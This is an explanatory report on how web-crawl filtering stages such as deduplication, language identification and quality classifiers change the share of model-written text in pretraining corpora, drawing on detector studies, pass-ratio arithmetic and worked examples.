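# Whether deduplication and quality filtering raise or lower the share of model-written text in pretraining corpora

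## How a web crawl is filtered into training text

Developers first train large language models on a pretraining corpus, which contains trillions of words, mostly from the public web. Only a small part of the web ends up in the corpus. Software removes the menus and adverts from each page, sets aside pages in other languages, and discards duplicates and text that looks low-quality. Since the release of ChatGPT at the end of 2022, a growing share of the unfiltered web text has been model-written, meaning that a language model generated or substantially rewrote it, regardless of who published it.

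If a filter keeps polished model-written prose more often than human prose, the corpus will contain a larger share of model-written text than the web does. The next model trains on that corpus, and some of what it writes goes onto the web for the next crawl. A filter that favors human prose would make the corpus more human than the web. The usual filters test for language, tidiness, repetition and quality, but not for who wrote the page, so only measurement can show whether they raise or lower the model-written share.

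### From a web page to a corpus

Suppose a heating firm has a chatbot write 600 words on why boilers lose pressure and posts them on its website, under a menu and above a cookie notice. The page becomes available as training text when a crawler fetches it. Most open corpora start from Common Crawl, a non-profit foundation that scans the public web every month or two and publishes each scan as a dated snapshot. The April 2024 snapshot held 2.7 billion pages, according to *FineWeb*, a report by the AI company Hugging Face on how it built a large open corpus. At this stage, the only pages excluded are those the crawler can't reach, because they are behind logins or on sites that block crawlers. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that large crawls favour wikis, news sites and blogs, and lean heavily towards English,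 so a snapshot is not a random sample of the internet.

An extraction program then pulls the 600 words out of the surrounding code and leaves out the menu and the cookie notice. Many pages are dropped at this step because they have too little text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that only 58% of captures across 71 snapshots from 2019 to 2026 held at least 500 characters of main text. The choice of program also affects the model trained on the text. Hugging Face processed one 2019 snapshot twice, once from the plain-text files that Common Crawl supplies and once with a dedicated extractor. The plain-text files gave about 254 billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and the extractor about 200 billion, but the model trained on the larger set performed worse because much of the extra text was menus and other boilerplate.

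Language identification checks whether a page is in the language the developers want. FineWeb keeps a page if a small classifier gives it a score of at least 0.65 for English. *FineWeb2* (2025), which covers the multilingual successor, reports that about 40% of extracted documents reach that score. Surface rules check visible features such as length, symbols, repeated lines and the share of lines that end in a punctuation mark. The boiler page passes these rules easily because it consists of a few tidy paragraphs of full sentences.

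Duplicate removal compares the page with the others in the collection and keeps one copy from each group of matches. If an agency sold the same 600 words to forty heating firms, this step removes thirty-nine of the copies. The last stage is a quality classifier, a small model that scores each page and is often trained to imitate ratings by a large language model. The developers keep the pages that score above a threshold. The classifier behind FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb, scores how educational a page is from 0 to 5. With the threshold at 3, it removed 92% of what remained after the earlier stages.

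Two reports give the size of a corpus at intermediate stages of filtering. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) counts tokens, while *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on a family of open models, counts documents.

| After this stage | Tokens left (Penedo and colleagues) | Web documents left (*Olmo 3*) |
|---|---|---|
| Text extraction | – | 252.6 billion |
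| Language identification and surface rules | 36 trillion | 38.8 billion |
| Duplicate removal | 20 trillion | 9.7 billion |
| Further surface rules | 15 trillion | no such step |
| Quality classifier | 1.3 trillion (FineWeb-Edu) | 3.15 billion (final training mix) |

About one in eighty extracted documents reached the Olmo 3 mix. The classifier sorts the pages on each topic into twenty tiers, and the developers decide how much to take from each tier instead of applying a single cutoff.

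The order of the stages varies. The FineWeb pipeline identifies the language early and applies some surface rules before duplicate removal and others after it. The Olmo 3 pipeline applies most surface rules before language identification. *MoganBert-TR* (2026) applies language identification, surface rules and a quality classifier to its Turkish corpus in a single pass, then removes near-duplicates.

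### Pass rates and pass ratios

The pass rate of a filter is the share of documents of a given kind that it keeps. Dividing the pass rate of model-written pages by the pass rate of human pages gives the pass ratio, R. Above 1, the filter amplifies model-written text; below 1, it suppresses it. If p is the model-written share before filtering, the share afterwards is

pR / (pR + 1 − p)

The formula comes from counting the pages that remain after filtering. In an invented crawl of 100 pages, 25 are model-written, so p is 25%. A quality classifier that keeps 60% of the model-written pages and 40% of the human ones has a pass ratio of 1.5. It leaves 15 model-written pages and 30 human pages, so the model-written share rises to 33%. A duplicate remover that keeps 30% of the model-written pages and 60% of the human ones has a pass ratio of 0.5. Applied to the original crawl, it leaves 7.5 model-written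 pages and 45 human pages, so the share falls to 14%. Applying both stages in succession leaves 4.5 model-written pages and 18 human pages, a share of 20%.

The arithmetic is easier with odds. The crawl starts with one model-written page for every three human-written ones, and each stage multiplies those odds by its R. Two stages with R values of 1.5 and 0.5 together multiply the odds by 0.75, so they end at one to four.

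A filter's effect on the model-written share depends on the ratio between the fractions of model-written and human pages it keeps. A classifier that keeps 6% of model-written pages and 4% of human pages raises the share as much as one that keeps 60% and 40%, so we can't tell from the 92% that FineWeb-Edu's classifier removed whether it raised or lowered the share. Stricter filters can, however, change the share more. If 25% of a crawl is model-written, a stage that discards one page in ten can raise the share to no more than 28%, if every discarded page is human, and lower it to no less than 17%, if every one is model-written. A stage that discards nine in ten could leave any share.

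Even language identification has a pass ratio noticeably above 1, although it doesn't assess the quality of the prose. In the August 2026 snapshot, Visokay and colleagues estimated that about 24% of all pages, but 33% of English-only pages, contained model-written text. By the formula, a filter that kept exactly those English-only pages would have a ratio of a little over 1.5. If it also kept every page that mixes English with another language, the ratio would be about 1.2.

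Ratios can be multiplied only if each one is measured on the documents that the previous stage kept. Suppose that half of all human pages are untidy and no model-written page is. A surface rule that drops untidy pages has a ratio of 2, and so does a classifier that drops the same pages, when measured on the raw crawl. Multiplying the two gives 4, which would raise the model-written share from 25% to 57%. But if the classifier runs after the surface rule, it has no untidy pages left to drop, so its ratio is 1 and the share rises only to 40%.

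Duplicate removal depends even more on the earlier steps, because whether a page is kept depends on which other pages are in the collection. Penedo and colleagues started with 36 trillion tokens from 96 snapshots. They kept 20 trillion when they removed duplicates within each snapshot separately, and 4 trillion when they compared all the snapshots with one another. A pass ratio for this stage therefore applies only to a particular collection and method of comparison.

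### Generated, edited and translated pages

The boiler page is fully generated. If a nurse drafts a post about her ward and has a chatbot rework the prose, the result is an edited page. The facts and opinions are hers, and the phrasing is partly the model's. A filter that responds to phrasing may treat both pages alike, but removing the nurse's page also removes a person's facts and opinions, which the boiler page never had. Most published counts combine generated and edited pages. Visokay and colleagues count any text that a model generated or revised. The Pew Research Center, in an August 2026 survey of English-language pages, looked for those "likely written or substantially edited by AI". On the same pages, a count that includes light revision will be higher than one that requires substantial rewriting.

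Machine translation is a separate, older issue. Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024) found in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* that it makes up a large fraction of web text in lower-resource languages, those with little text online. Its quality ranges from fluent to garbled, and according to *Human vs Machine Translation Detection* (2026), this variation makes it hard to detect in such languages. A quality filter might well pass the fluent translations and reject the garbled ones. A pass ratio measured on English chatbot prose does not predict how a filter will treat either kind.

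The share of model-written text also depends on whether one counts documents or tokens. Surveys of the web usually count pages, but models learn from tokens. If human-written pages averaged 1,200 words and model-written pages 600, then 25% of the pages would hold only 14% of the words. Filtering can change the two counts by very different amounts. One step in the *Olmo 3* pipeline, which cuts long passages that recur across the collection, removed 14% of the text but only about 1% of the documents. The web part of the final mix has a third as many documents as the pool it came from but 55% as many tokens, partly because the developers repeat some high-scoring documents.

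### Three comparisons

Some experiments change a page's style while keeping its content fixed. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) told a language model to rewrite 100,000 FineWeb documents in the style of Wikipedia without losing information, then ran three quality classifiers on both versions. Average scores rose with all three, and roughly 5% to 7% of the documents, depending on the classifier, went from rejected to accepted. This is good evidence about the effect of style, because little else changed between the versions. It does not give a pass ratio, because the model-written pages on the web are not rewrites of the human-written ones.

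The pass ratio compares the share of model-written pages that survive filtering with the share of human pages that do, taking both as they occur on the web, so subject matter counts as well as style. Penedo and colleagues found that the classifier behind FineWeb-Edu favours pages on education and history over those on business, entertainment and travel. Model-written text is more common on .com sites than on .edu or .gov sites. The polish of the boiler page could raise its score while its commercial subject lowers it. A classifier could therefore have a pass ratio below 1 even if it would score a model's rewrite of any given page higher than the original.

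Comparing a finished corpus with the raw crawl measures the combined effect of everything the developers did, including steps other than filtering. FineWeb pools snapshots going back to 2013, most of them older than ChatGPT, so its share of model-written text would be lower than a recent crawl's even if every filter had a ratio of exactly 1. An English corpus needs the English part of the crawl as its baseline, or the effect of language identification will look like an effect of quality filtering. Developers may also add model-written text. *Recycling the Web* (2025) presents a method that uses a language model to write improved versions of discarded low-quality documents and adds them to the training data.

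Hugging Face counted phrases typical of ChatGPT, such as "delve" and "rich tapestry", in each of its crawls and found a steep rise after early 2023. This count compares crawls from different dates, so it doesn't isolate the effect of filtering. Repeating it on a single snapshot before and after one filter would show whether that filter made the phrases more or less frequent.

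## How much model-written text is in the raw crawl

Visokay and colleagues estimate that about 24% of the August 2026 snapshot is model-written. Other measurements from 2025 and 2026 range from 10% of English pages to half of all new articles. A filter's effect on the share depends on the starting share. A quality classifier with a pass ratio of 1.5 would raise it from 10% to 14%, or from 33% to 42%. The measurements disagree partly because they count different things. They also rely on detectors, which classify a text as human or model-written from its wording and sometimes make mistakes.

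### Correcting for detector error

A detector wrongly flags some human pages and misses some model-written ones. Suppose it catches a fraction s of the model-written pages and flags a fraction f of the human ones. If p is the true model-written share, the share of pages it flags, F, is

F = ps + (1 − p)f

Solving for p gives

p = (F − f) / (s − f)

Suppose a detector catches 72% of model-written pages and wrongly flags 4.5% of human-written ones. If it flags 10% of a crawl, the true share of model-written pages is about 8%. If it flags 30%, the true share is about 38%. The flagged share overstates the true share when the true share is below about 14% and understates it above that.

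Visokay and colleagues measured roughly those error rates for their main detector on English text. Their study covers 71 snapshots from January 2019 to August 2026. From each snapshot, they drew up to 20,000 web domains and then a random set of pages within each domain, totaling 5.1 million pages. They took extra pages from heavily linked sites, which are rare, then weighted each group of pages by its real share of the snapshot.

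The main detector, Open Pangram, is a small language model that the detection company Pangram trained on labelled examples of human, edited and generated text. The other, Binoculars, needs no labelled examples and measures how predictable a text is to a pair of language models, since model-written text tends to be more predictable than human text. The team ran Binoculars only on pages with some English, because in tests the detector caught just 15% of model-written text in other languages.

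To measure false positives, they ran Open Pangram on the 30 snapshots from before 2022 and treated nearly every flag as an error, because almost nobody was publishing model-written pages then. They had set its threshold to wrongly flag 1% of the human text in a test collection, but in these snapshots it flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of pages that mix English with another language. The errors clustered on particular sites, so page templates were probably triggering the detector. They also ran Pangram's commercial detector on 20,100 of the old pages. It flagged two, neither of them among the 1,593 that Open Pangram had flagged.

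Misses are harder to measure because nobody has a labelled set of model-written pages from the live web, so Visokay and colleagues had to use test collections. Open Pangram caught 66% to 100% of the model-written English texts, depending on the collection, but only 36% of the non-English ones, which came from models of about 2023.

A Bayesian model then estimated the error rates and the model-written share together, with separate estimates by language, page length, domain type and number of links. It allowed each detector's error rates to shift once after 2021, since newer language models write differently. The estimated model-written share for August 2026 was 23.6%, with a 95% credible interval of 22.9% to 24.4%.

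That interval understates the uncertainty. The estimate stayed between 22.3% and 24.2% when the team varied most of the settings. It rose to 27.7% when they allowed no shift in the error rates, but that version fitted the data much worse. In a small pilot, they let the false-positive rate drift continuously after 2021, and the final share ranged from 9% to 22%. A rise in flags can mean more model-written text or more false positives, and the pages alone don't show which. The 24% figure therefore depends on the assumption that the error rates changed only once.

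The estimate also depends almost entirely on Open Pangram. Binoculars caught 34% to 73% of the model-written texts in the test collections, but it barely distinguished model-written web pages from human-written ones. In the initial calibration, its estimated chance of flagging a model-written page was within a few percentage points of its chance of flagging a human-written one. In the most recent snapshots, it flagged only 8% to 13% of the pages that Open Pangram flagged.

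### Pooling pages from the same site

*DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) uses Binoculars, a detector of model-written text, to classify whole sites instead of pages, with low error rates. For each site, it scores 15 English pages that have enough continuous prose and summarises the scores as nine percentiles, from the 10th to the 90th. A simple classifier then uses these percentiles to label the site as mostly model-written or not.

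The detection method was trained and tested on 10,000 sites from a 2014 crawl and on 1,172 copies of such sites in which a language model had replaced the main text. With one page per site, it missed about 15% of the model-written sites. With 15 pages per site, it missed 1.5% and wrongly flagged 0.12% of the human-written sites. The scores of human and model-written text overlap on single pages, but the errors on individual pages tend to average out if one source wrote the whole site.

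Pooling works only if the scores differ on average, and with newer language models they often don't. In September 2026, He and Govindan generated 67 sites with the latest version of a Wix site builder, and their method detected none. It also missed every test site written by GPT-6 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5. Pangram's commercial detector identified all the new Wix sites, but running it on 100,000 sites would cost over $100,000, compared with about $300 for Binoculars.

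Binoculars has two other weaknesses that may help explain why it did so much worse in the page survey. Visokay and colleagues count edited pages as well as generated ones, and in their tests Binoculars flagged only 34% of texts that people had written together with a language model, while Open Pangram flagged 94%. Web formatting also lowers its detection rate. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) found that Binoculars caught all the generated texts in a set when they were in plain form, but only 89% when the same texts were inside a web page's code.

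### Why the counts differ

Dolezal and colleagues also measured how much new web text is model-written, using pages from the Internet Archive. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* sampled 10,000 English pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, a May 2026 report by the marketing agency Graphite, covers 55,400 English articles from Common Crawl.

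| Measurement | What it counts | Model-written share |
|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages, August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages, August 2026 | 33% |
| Pew Research Center | English pages, July 2026 | 10% |
| Pew Research Center | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release, July 2026 | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly published English pages, mid-2025 | 35% |
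| Graphite | New English articles, first quarter of 2026 | 50% |
| He and Govindan | English sites first archived in January–July 2026 | 21% |

The age of the pages explains much of the spread. A snapshot includes pages older than ChatGPT. Both Pew figures come from the same sample, and the share more than triples when the older pages are excluded. But only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, so Pew warns that the 35% figure describes dated pages, not the whole recent web. Dolezal and colleagues also measured new text, because they took the oldest archived copy of each page. They judged each page by its longest paragraph.

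Graphite's sample is narrower still, including only articles and list-style posts with a publication date and at least 100 words. It counts an article as model-written when most of the text is. Detector error is unlikely to explain the high figure. Graphite averaged the results of three commercial detectors, each of which wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of 15,700 articles from before ChatGPT. On average, they also missed fewer than 2% of the articles Graphite generated with three recent models, but Graphite did not test articles that a person had edited. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet*, a report on an earlier Graphite study, points out that some paywalled sites block Common Crawl, so the sample may underrepresent human-written articles. That matters less for a corpus made from Common Crawl, which lacks the same articles.

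The model-written share of new articles has stayed near 50% since early 2025. Visokay and colleagues found that the share of the whole crawl grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. The crawl's share can keep rising while the share of new articles is flat, because each batch of new pages contains more model-written text than the existing stock, but the rise should slow as the stock catches up. It may have sped up instead because shop and service pages, which Graphite leaves out, moved to model-written text later than articles did. Owners may also be rewriting old pages with a language model without changing the date.

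Counting sites gives yet another result, because a ten-page blog and a content farm have the same weight if both are mostly model-written. He and Govindan found 18 sites under one advertising account with more than 290,000 posts between them. A site count would record all those posts as 18 entries. It can also miss model-written text, since an old site that has recently switched to model-written posts may not count as mostly model-written. Of 34,172 sites with enough pages from before and after ChatGPT's release, 14% showed a clear shift towards machine-like scores.

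The 21% in the table covers only the newest sites. Across all 117,069 sites in the sample, which date from 2020 to 2026, the share was 7.3%. It rose from 2.0% among sites first archived in the second half of 2022 to a peak of 25.0% among those first archived in the first half of 2025. The later fall may not be real, since it coincides with the arrival of models whose text the method can't detect, and the 2026 figure is based on only 2,839 sites. He and Govindan treat all their figures as lower bounds.

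The widest disagreement is between Pew's 10% and the 33% that Visokay and colleagues give for English-only pages, even though both studies used Open Pangram on Common Crawl pages from the same summer. Pew's figure is the raw share of pages flagged, but correcting it for detector errors would not close the gap. Pew's version of the detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. If it catches 72% of model-written pages, the corrected share is about 13%.

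The choice of pages and text explains more of the gap between the two estimates. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, about two-fifths of all captures. If all those pages were human-written, a model-written share of 33% would fall to about 19%. They also ran their detector on only the extracted main text, whereas Pew used the body text of the whole page. They estimate that their detector would flag 13% to 19% of pages if they skipped extraction and included every English capture. Pew's figure is still lower, perhaps because Pew used a different cutoff, which it chose to match the results of Pangram's commercial detector.

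For an English corpus, 33% is the more useful baseline, because the pages that reach the later filters after text extraction and length rules are close to the set that Visokay and colleagues counted.

Pew also counted signs of model-written text that don't require a detector. Em dashes became about twice as frequent on English pages between early 2023 and 2026. Words that language models favour, such as "delve" and "testament", also more than doubled in frequency, but nearly all of that increase came before early 2024. Someone relying on these words alone would have concluded that the growth in model-written text had stopped, even though Pew's detector flagged more than twice as many .com pages in early 2026 as in early 2024.

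### Where the model-written pages are

Model-written text is much more common on some kinds of page than on others, so a filter can change the model-written share even if it ignores the prose. The table gives the August 2026 estimates from Visokay and colleagues. The last column shows the pass ratio of an imaginary filter that keeps every page in one group and no others. This ratio is the odds that a page in the group is model-written, divided by the same odds for the whole snapshot.

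| Pages kept | Model-written share | Pass ratio |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% | 1.6 |
| 300 words or more | 30.2% | 1.4 |
| .com | 29.5% | 1.4 |
| Least-linked sites | 27.5% | 1.2 |
| Under 150 words | 15.2% | 0.6 |
| .org | 14.6% | 0.6 |
| Most-linked sites | 11.6% | 0.4 |
| .edu | 6.1% | 0.2 |
| .gov | 5.8% | 0.2 |

Visokay and colleagues sorted sites into tiers by PageRank, a score that rises with the number and importance of the sites that link to a site. The top tier has a few hundred domains, including those of WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and the European Union. The bottom tier has 90% of all domains and about two-fifths of the pages, and includes the sites of a dog-walking service in Louisville and a French roofing contractor. The two lowest tiers account for 79% of the growth in model-written text since the end of 2021.

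Differences in language, length and domain type explain little of the gap between tiers. When the team gave every tier the same mix of pages, the estimates barely changed, coming to 11.1% for the top tier and 26.7% for the bottom. The difference between .com and .edu also remains after this adjustment. The domain types fall in the same order in Pew's raw counts, with signs of model authorship on about 9% of .com pages in early 2026 and about 1% of .edu and .gov pages.

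Financial incentives probably explain part of the pattern. He and Govindan found that 80% of the mostly model-written sites in the crawl had a clear financial incentive, such as a paid service or advertising, compared with 60% of the other sites.

The figures for length are less certain. Detectors work worst on short texts, but Visokay and colleagues had to assume that their detector caught the same fraction of model-written text at every length, so the real difference between long and short pages may be smaller. If longer pages do contain model-written text more often, a rule that drops short pages raises the model-written share.

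Real filters favour one kind of page without excluding the rest, and this is enough to change the model-written share. In a hypothetical crawl of 900 .com pages and 100 .edu pages, with the model-written shares from the table, about 27% of pages are model-written. A classifier that favours educational subjects keeps 10% of the .com pages and 50% of the .edu pages, and within each group it keeps human and model-written pages at the same rate. About 21% of the remaining 90 .com pages and 50 .edu pages are model-written. The classifier's pass ratio is about 0.7 for the whole crawl but exactly 1 within each group.

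## Removing duplicates by wording and by meaning

Duplicate removal keeps one page from each group of copies, so its pass rate for any kind of text is one divided by the average number of copies of each distinct text. If human texts have h copies each on average, counting the original, and model-written texts have m, the filter keeps 1/h of the human pages and 1/m of the model-written ones. The pass ratio is therefore

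R = h / m

If each human text occurs three times on average (h = 3) and each model-written text twice (m = 2), R is 1.5. The teams that report duplicate rates did not separate human-written pages from model-written ones, so the evidence on h and m is indirect. Both values also depend on what a method counts as a copy.

### Repeated passages

*Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) described two methods of removing duplicates, one of which cuts passages that recur word for word. The program joins all the documents into one long string and sorts every position in it alphabetically by the text that starts there. For the word "banana", the sorted list is a, ana, anana, banana, na, nana. Sorting puts repeated strings next to each other, like the two entries that begin with "ana", so a single pass down the list finds every repetition without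 comparing documents in pairs. If two documents share at least 50 tokens in a row, the program cuts the passage from one of them and keeps the rest of that document.

Deduplication removed 7% of the tokens in C4, a filtered web crawl from 2019, even though its makers had already removed duplicate paragraphs. One 61-word sentence of wedding-design advice appeared 61,036 times.

Exact matching assumes that people rarely put an idea into identical words unless one of them is copying. Language models also rarely repeat existing wording, except when they reproduce passages from their training data. Lee and colleagues found that over 1% of the tokens their 1.5-billion-parameter model produced without a prompt belonged to memorised passages. Training on deduplicated text cut that rate tenfold. If current models reproduce training text at similar rates, exact matching removes very little of what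 they write.

### How MinHash compares whole pages

The other method, MinHash, looks for pages that share most of their wording. It first splits each page into overlapping sequences of words, usually five words long. A 600-word page has 596 five-word sequences. The overlap between two pages is their Jaccard similarity, s, which is the number of sequences found in both pages divided by the number found in either.

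Computing s for every pair among billions of pages would take too long, so MinHash replaces each page with a short signature. A hash function assigns a fixed but effectively random number to every five-word sequence, and the program keeps only the lowest number for each page. When the sequences of two pages are pooled, each sequence is equally likely to have the lowest number. The two pages have the same minimum only if the sequence with the lowest number occurs in both, so the chance that their minimums match is s.

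Penedo and colleagues repeated this with 112 hash functions for FineWeb and divided the results into 14 bands of 8. Two pages match if all eight numbers agree in at least one band. With b bands of r numbers each, the chance of a match is

P = 1 − (1 − s^r)^b

At s = 0.75, each band has a 0.75^8, or 10%, chance of agreeing, and the chance that at least one of the 14 agrees is 77%. At s = 0.2, each band agrees less than three times in a million, and the chance of a match is about 0.004%. If page A matches C and page B matches C, all three go into one group, even if A and B do not match each other. The program keeps one page from each group at random.

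The table applies the formula to a 600-word page and a copy with words replaced at regular intervals. Each replaced word changes five sequences, so the overlap falls quickly.

| Words replaced in the copy | Overlap s | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 0.82 | 95% |
| 1 in 20 | 0.60 | 21% |
| 1 in 10 | 0.33 | 0.2% |

Lee and colleagues used 450 bands of 20, which gives a sharper cutoff. At s = 0.7, their method has a 30% chance of matching two texts, compared with 56% for FineWeb. They also required the two texts to be more than 80% similar when compared token by token.

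MinHash therefore catches a light edit but misses a rewrite. If the agency with forty heating firms as customers has a chatbot write a new boiler article for each from the same prompt, instead of reselling one, all forty articles will almost certainly survive deduplication. Two of them would have to share a third of their five-word sequences to reach an overlap of even 0.2, which would be high for such articles. If a firm has a chatbot reword a competitor's page, the new page will usually survive too, because rewording changes far more than one word in ten.

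Very large numbers of similar articles could change this. Among 1,000 articles with an overlap of 0.2, each has at most a 3.6% chance of matching any of the others, and among 10,000 the limit is 36%. But the limit falls steeply as the overlap shrinks. At an overlap of 0.1, it is about 0.01% for 1,000 articles.

### Which copies disappear

Human-written texts lose the most to deduplication when people pass them on unchanged. Lee and colleagues found near-duplicates in 0.4% of English Wikipedia pages, 3% of C4 and 14% of RealNews, a collection of articles from news sites. Many of the news duplicates were the same article on several sites. Deduplication keeps one copy of a wire story that a hundred newspapers print, or of a petition or union statement that a thousand members post. The corpus also keeps only one copy of a template letter that a campaign gives its supporters, but it keeps nearly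 all the letters if the campaign gives them a chatbot prompt instead.

Generated corpora contain few near-duplicates, at least by strict tests. *QVAC Genesis III* (2026), which describes a synthetic corpus on science and engineering, reports that MinHash found 1,729 near-duplicates among 159.6 million generated documents, or about one in 92,000. The paper takes this as confirmation that the texts are highly diverse, but the test compared sequences of 60 words instead of five. A copy with one word changed in every sixty would share almost no such sequences with its original. The result therefore rules out large-scale verbatim copying but is little evidence about looser repetition.

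People who build synthetic corpora also choose their prompts to avoid repetition. When Hugging Face described how it made one such corpus, Cosmopedia, it listed prompts that cover many topics "with few duplicates" as a main lesson. Nobody coordinates the prompts used to generate pages on the live web, where thousands of firms may ask for the same article about boilers. Their pages would still differ in wording, but probably less than the texts in a curated corpus.

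MinHash catches generated text that fills in a template. Much of the duplicate text that Lee and colleagues saw in C4 and Wikipedia was computer-generated, with only the names, places, products or dates changed. In one pair of flight adverts, only the route, the months and the number of weekly flights differed. Simple template software from before ChatGPT produced this text, but a language model can produce similar patterns. *Fine-T2I* (2026) describes a dataset for training image generators, for which models wrote millions of image descriptions. It rejects MinHash because many of the descriptions shared phrasing but differed in important details, and MinHash would have deleted them.

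Templated pages survive MinHash deduplication if enough of their text varies. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found groups of up to hundreds of thousands of such pages remaining after MinHash in *CuraWeb*, an English corpus built by the Chinese company Meituan. The pages included salary calculators for each state and tax pages for each jurisdiction.

Mirrored pages are an easier case, because deduplication matches copies of a generated article as readily as copies of a human one. It would remove all but a small fraction of the posts on the 18 sites that He and Govindan traced to one advertising account if the sites shared them, but hardly any if a model wrote each one separately. For ordinary articles, h is probably larger than m, because people reprint articles, while a model can write a new one for almost nothing. For shop and listing pages, m could easily be larger.

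### Copies of the same page in different snapshots

When developers pool many snapshots, most copies come from Common Crawl fetching the same page repeatedly, not from people copying text. Each fetch of an unchanged page adds another copy. Li and colleagues pooled snapshots from 2013 to 2024 and found 41.4 billion distinct texts among 184.9 billion documents, an average of about 4.5 identical copies of each text. In *Most of the data is duplicated?*, a discussion on the FineWeb-Edu download page, a user called underspirit reported that 75% of that dataset's texts were exact duplicates. FineWeb removes duplicates only within each snapshot, so copies from different snapshots remain.

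Recrawling raises the share of human text in the pooled data, because a page from 2014 has had many more chances to be fetched than one from 2025. Removing duplicates across all snapshots undoes this effect. Suppose a pool contains 100 human pages that each appear in eight snapshots and 25 model-written pages that each appear in two. The model-written share of the documents is 6%. After global duplicate removal, one copy of each page remains and the share is 20%. The pass ratio is 8/2, or 4, even if people copy both kinds of text equally often.

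Penedo and colleagues tested how removing duplicates globally affects a corpus's quality. They started with the newest snapshot and worked backwards, discarding every page that matched one already processed. The oldest snapshots lost as much as 90% of their text. A model trained on 350 billion of the remaining tokens scored little better than one trained on text with no duplicates removed, and far below one trained on RefinedWeb, an earlier open corpus.

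To find out why, they took a snapshot from late 2013 and trained one model on the roughly 31 billion tokens that had survived and another on text that the process had removed. The removed text came to 460 billion tokens, or 171 billion after they took out the duplicates within it. The model trained on the removed text did better. In the samples they looked at, the surviving text had more adverts, jumbled lists of keywords and badly formatted pages.

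Removing duplicates within each snapshot separately left five times as much text, and a model trained on a sample of it matched RefinedWeb. Penedo and colleagues then tried four lighter methods of removing duplicates across all snapshots from the text that remained. Keeping one page per web address removed 71.5% of the tokens, and three ways of removing repeated lines removed 78% to 85%. All four made the resulting models worse. Their explanation is that most of the benefit comes from removing groups with hundreds of thousands of copies. A page with fewer than about a hundred copies may have stayed online through many crawls, and removing its extra copies gives more weight to pages that appeared once and vanished.

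In the 2013 snapshot, text without a copy was worse than average, but this may not be true of a recent snapshot. A newly generated article also has no copies, but it is fluent and well formatted, so rules that would remove a list of keywords are likely to keep it. Global removal gives both the keyword list and the generated article the same weight as a reference page that has been online for ten years.

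### Matching by meaning

Semantic deduplication is meant to catch the repetition that MinHash misses. It uses embeddings, lists of numbers that a small language model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The similarity of two embeddings is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way. SemDeDup, which Abbas and colleagues introduced in 2023, computes an embedding for every document, clusters the documents and compares only those in the same cluster. If the similarity of two documents is above a chosen threshold, it drops one.

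*ManufactuBERT* (2025), which presents a language model for manufacturing, applied MinHash and then SemDeDup to FineWeb pages about manufacturing, and together they removed about 80% of the documents. Many of these were probably copies of the same pages from different snapshots. Li and colleagues report figures for each stage. MinHash cut their corpus from 23.3 billion documents to 8.0 billion, and a semantic stage cut it to 6.4 billion, a further 19%. If a quarter of the documents were model-written before a stage that removed 19%, the share afterwards could be anywhere from 7% to 31%, depending on which documents were removed.

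Matching by meaning should probably remove more of the model-written articles, because a language model asked the same thing many times tends to return to the same points in new words. The forty boiler articles would probably all list a leaking valve, a recently bled radiator and a faulty expansion vessel. Their wording differs enough for MinHash to miss them, but their embeddings should be close together. Forty plumbers might mention the same faults, but they would also write about particular customers, brands and complaints. In that case m, the average number of semantic copies for generated text, is larger than h, the same average for human text, and the pass ratio is below 1. Hugging Face notes in its FineWeb report that semantic matching can be important when generating large amounts of synthetic data.

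How well this works in practice depends on the threshold. Li and colleagues found that the duplicates MinHash had left were mainly templated pages and later versions of the same page with small changes. Neither kind is a new article that repeats familiar ideas. A strict threshold may leave most of the forty boiler articles in place.

A looser threshold catches paraphrases regardless of who wrote them. Roy Dipta, Padia and Ferraro (2026), in *DECOMPOSERL*, needed a varied set of claims to train a fact-checking model. MinHash missed paraphrased claims, so they added a semantic pass that kept the first version of a claim and dropped any later one whose cosine similarity to it was 0.70 or more. That suits their purpose, since a model learns little from checking the same claim twice. Applied to web pages, the same rule would keep only one of two pages whose writers had reached the same view independently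 and worded it differently. The corpus would then lose information about how many people hold that view.

The method also makes many mistakes. Li and colleagues measured how often pairs at each level of similarity were not duplicates. They then tried a voting system that adds 2 to 8 points to a document's score for each close match and removes the document only when the score reaches 10.

| Cosine similarity | Wrong matches, single comparison | Wrong matches, voting |
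|---|---|---|
| 0.99–1.00 | 37.5% | 28.0% |
| 0.95–0.96 | 54.5% | 29.7% |
| 0.90–0.92 | 85.0% | 44.4% |

More than half of the matches with similarity scores just above 0.95, a common threshold, were wrong. Specialist documents are especially prone to false matches because they share so much terminology. The embedding model matters too. One of the four models that Li and colleagues tested gave too much weight to the beginning of a text, and over 40% of its high-similarity matches were wrong.

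Under the voting system, no single match is enough to remove a document, so if two people happen to write nearly the same thing, both documents are kept. A document is at risk only if it has several close neighbours. This can happen when a model has produced thousands of similar articles on a topic, but also when thousands of people have expressed a popular opinion in similar terms.

Suppose 300 residents post comments on a local paper's website objecting to a new bypass, mostly because of the noise, and a content farm publishes 300 generated articles on the pros and cons of bypasses. A strict similarity threshold keeps nearly all of these texts. Loosening it should remove the generated articles first if the residents mention their own streets and gardens, but it might remove the comments first if most are two lines about noise. No published measurement shows which case is more common on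 the web.

Li and colleagues checked whether semantic removal changed the mix of subjects by measuring entropy, which is higher when documents are spread more evenly across topics. It fell only from 4.427 to 4.417 bits, so the semantic stage hardly changed the balance between subjects. Entropy across topics does not measure the balance of authors or opinions within a subject.

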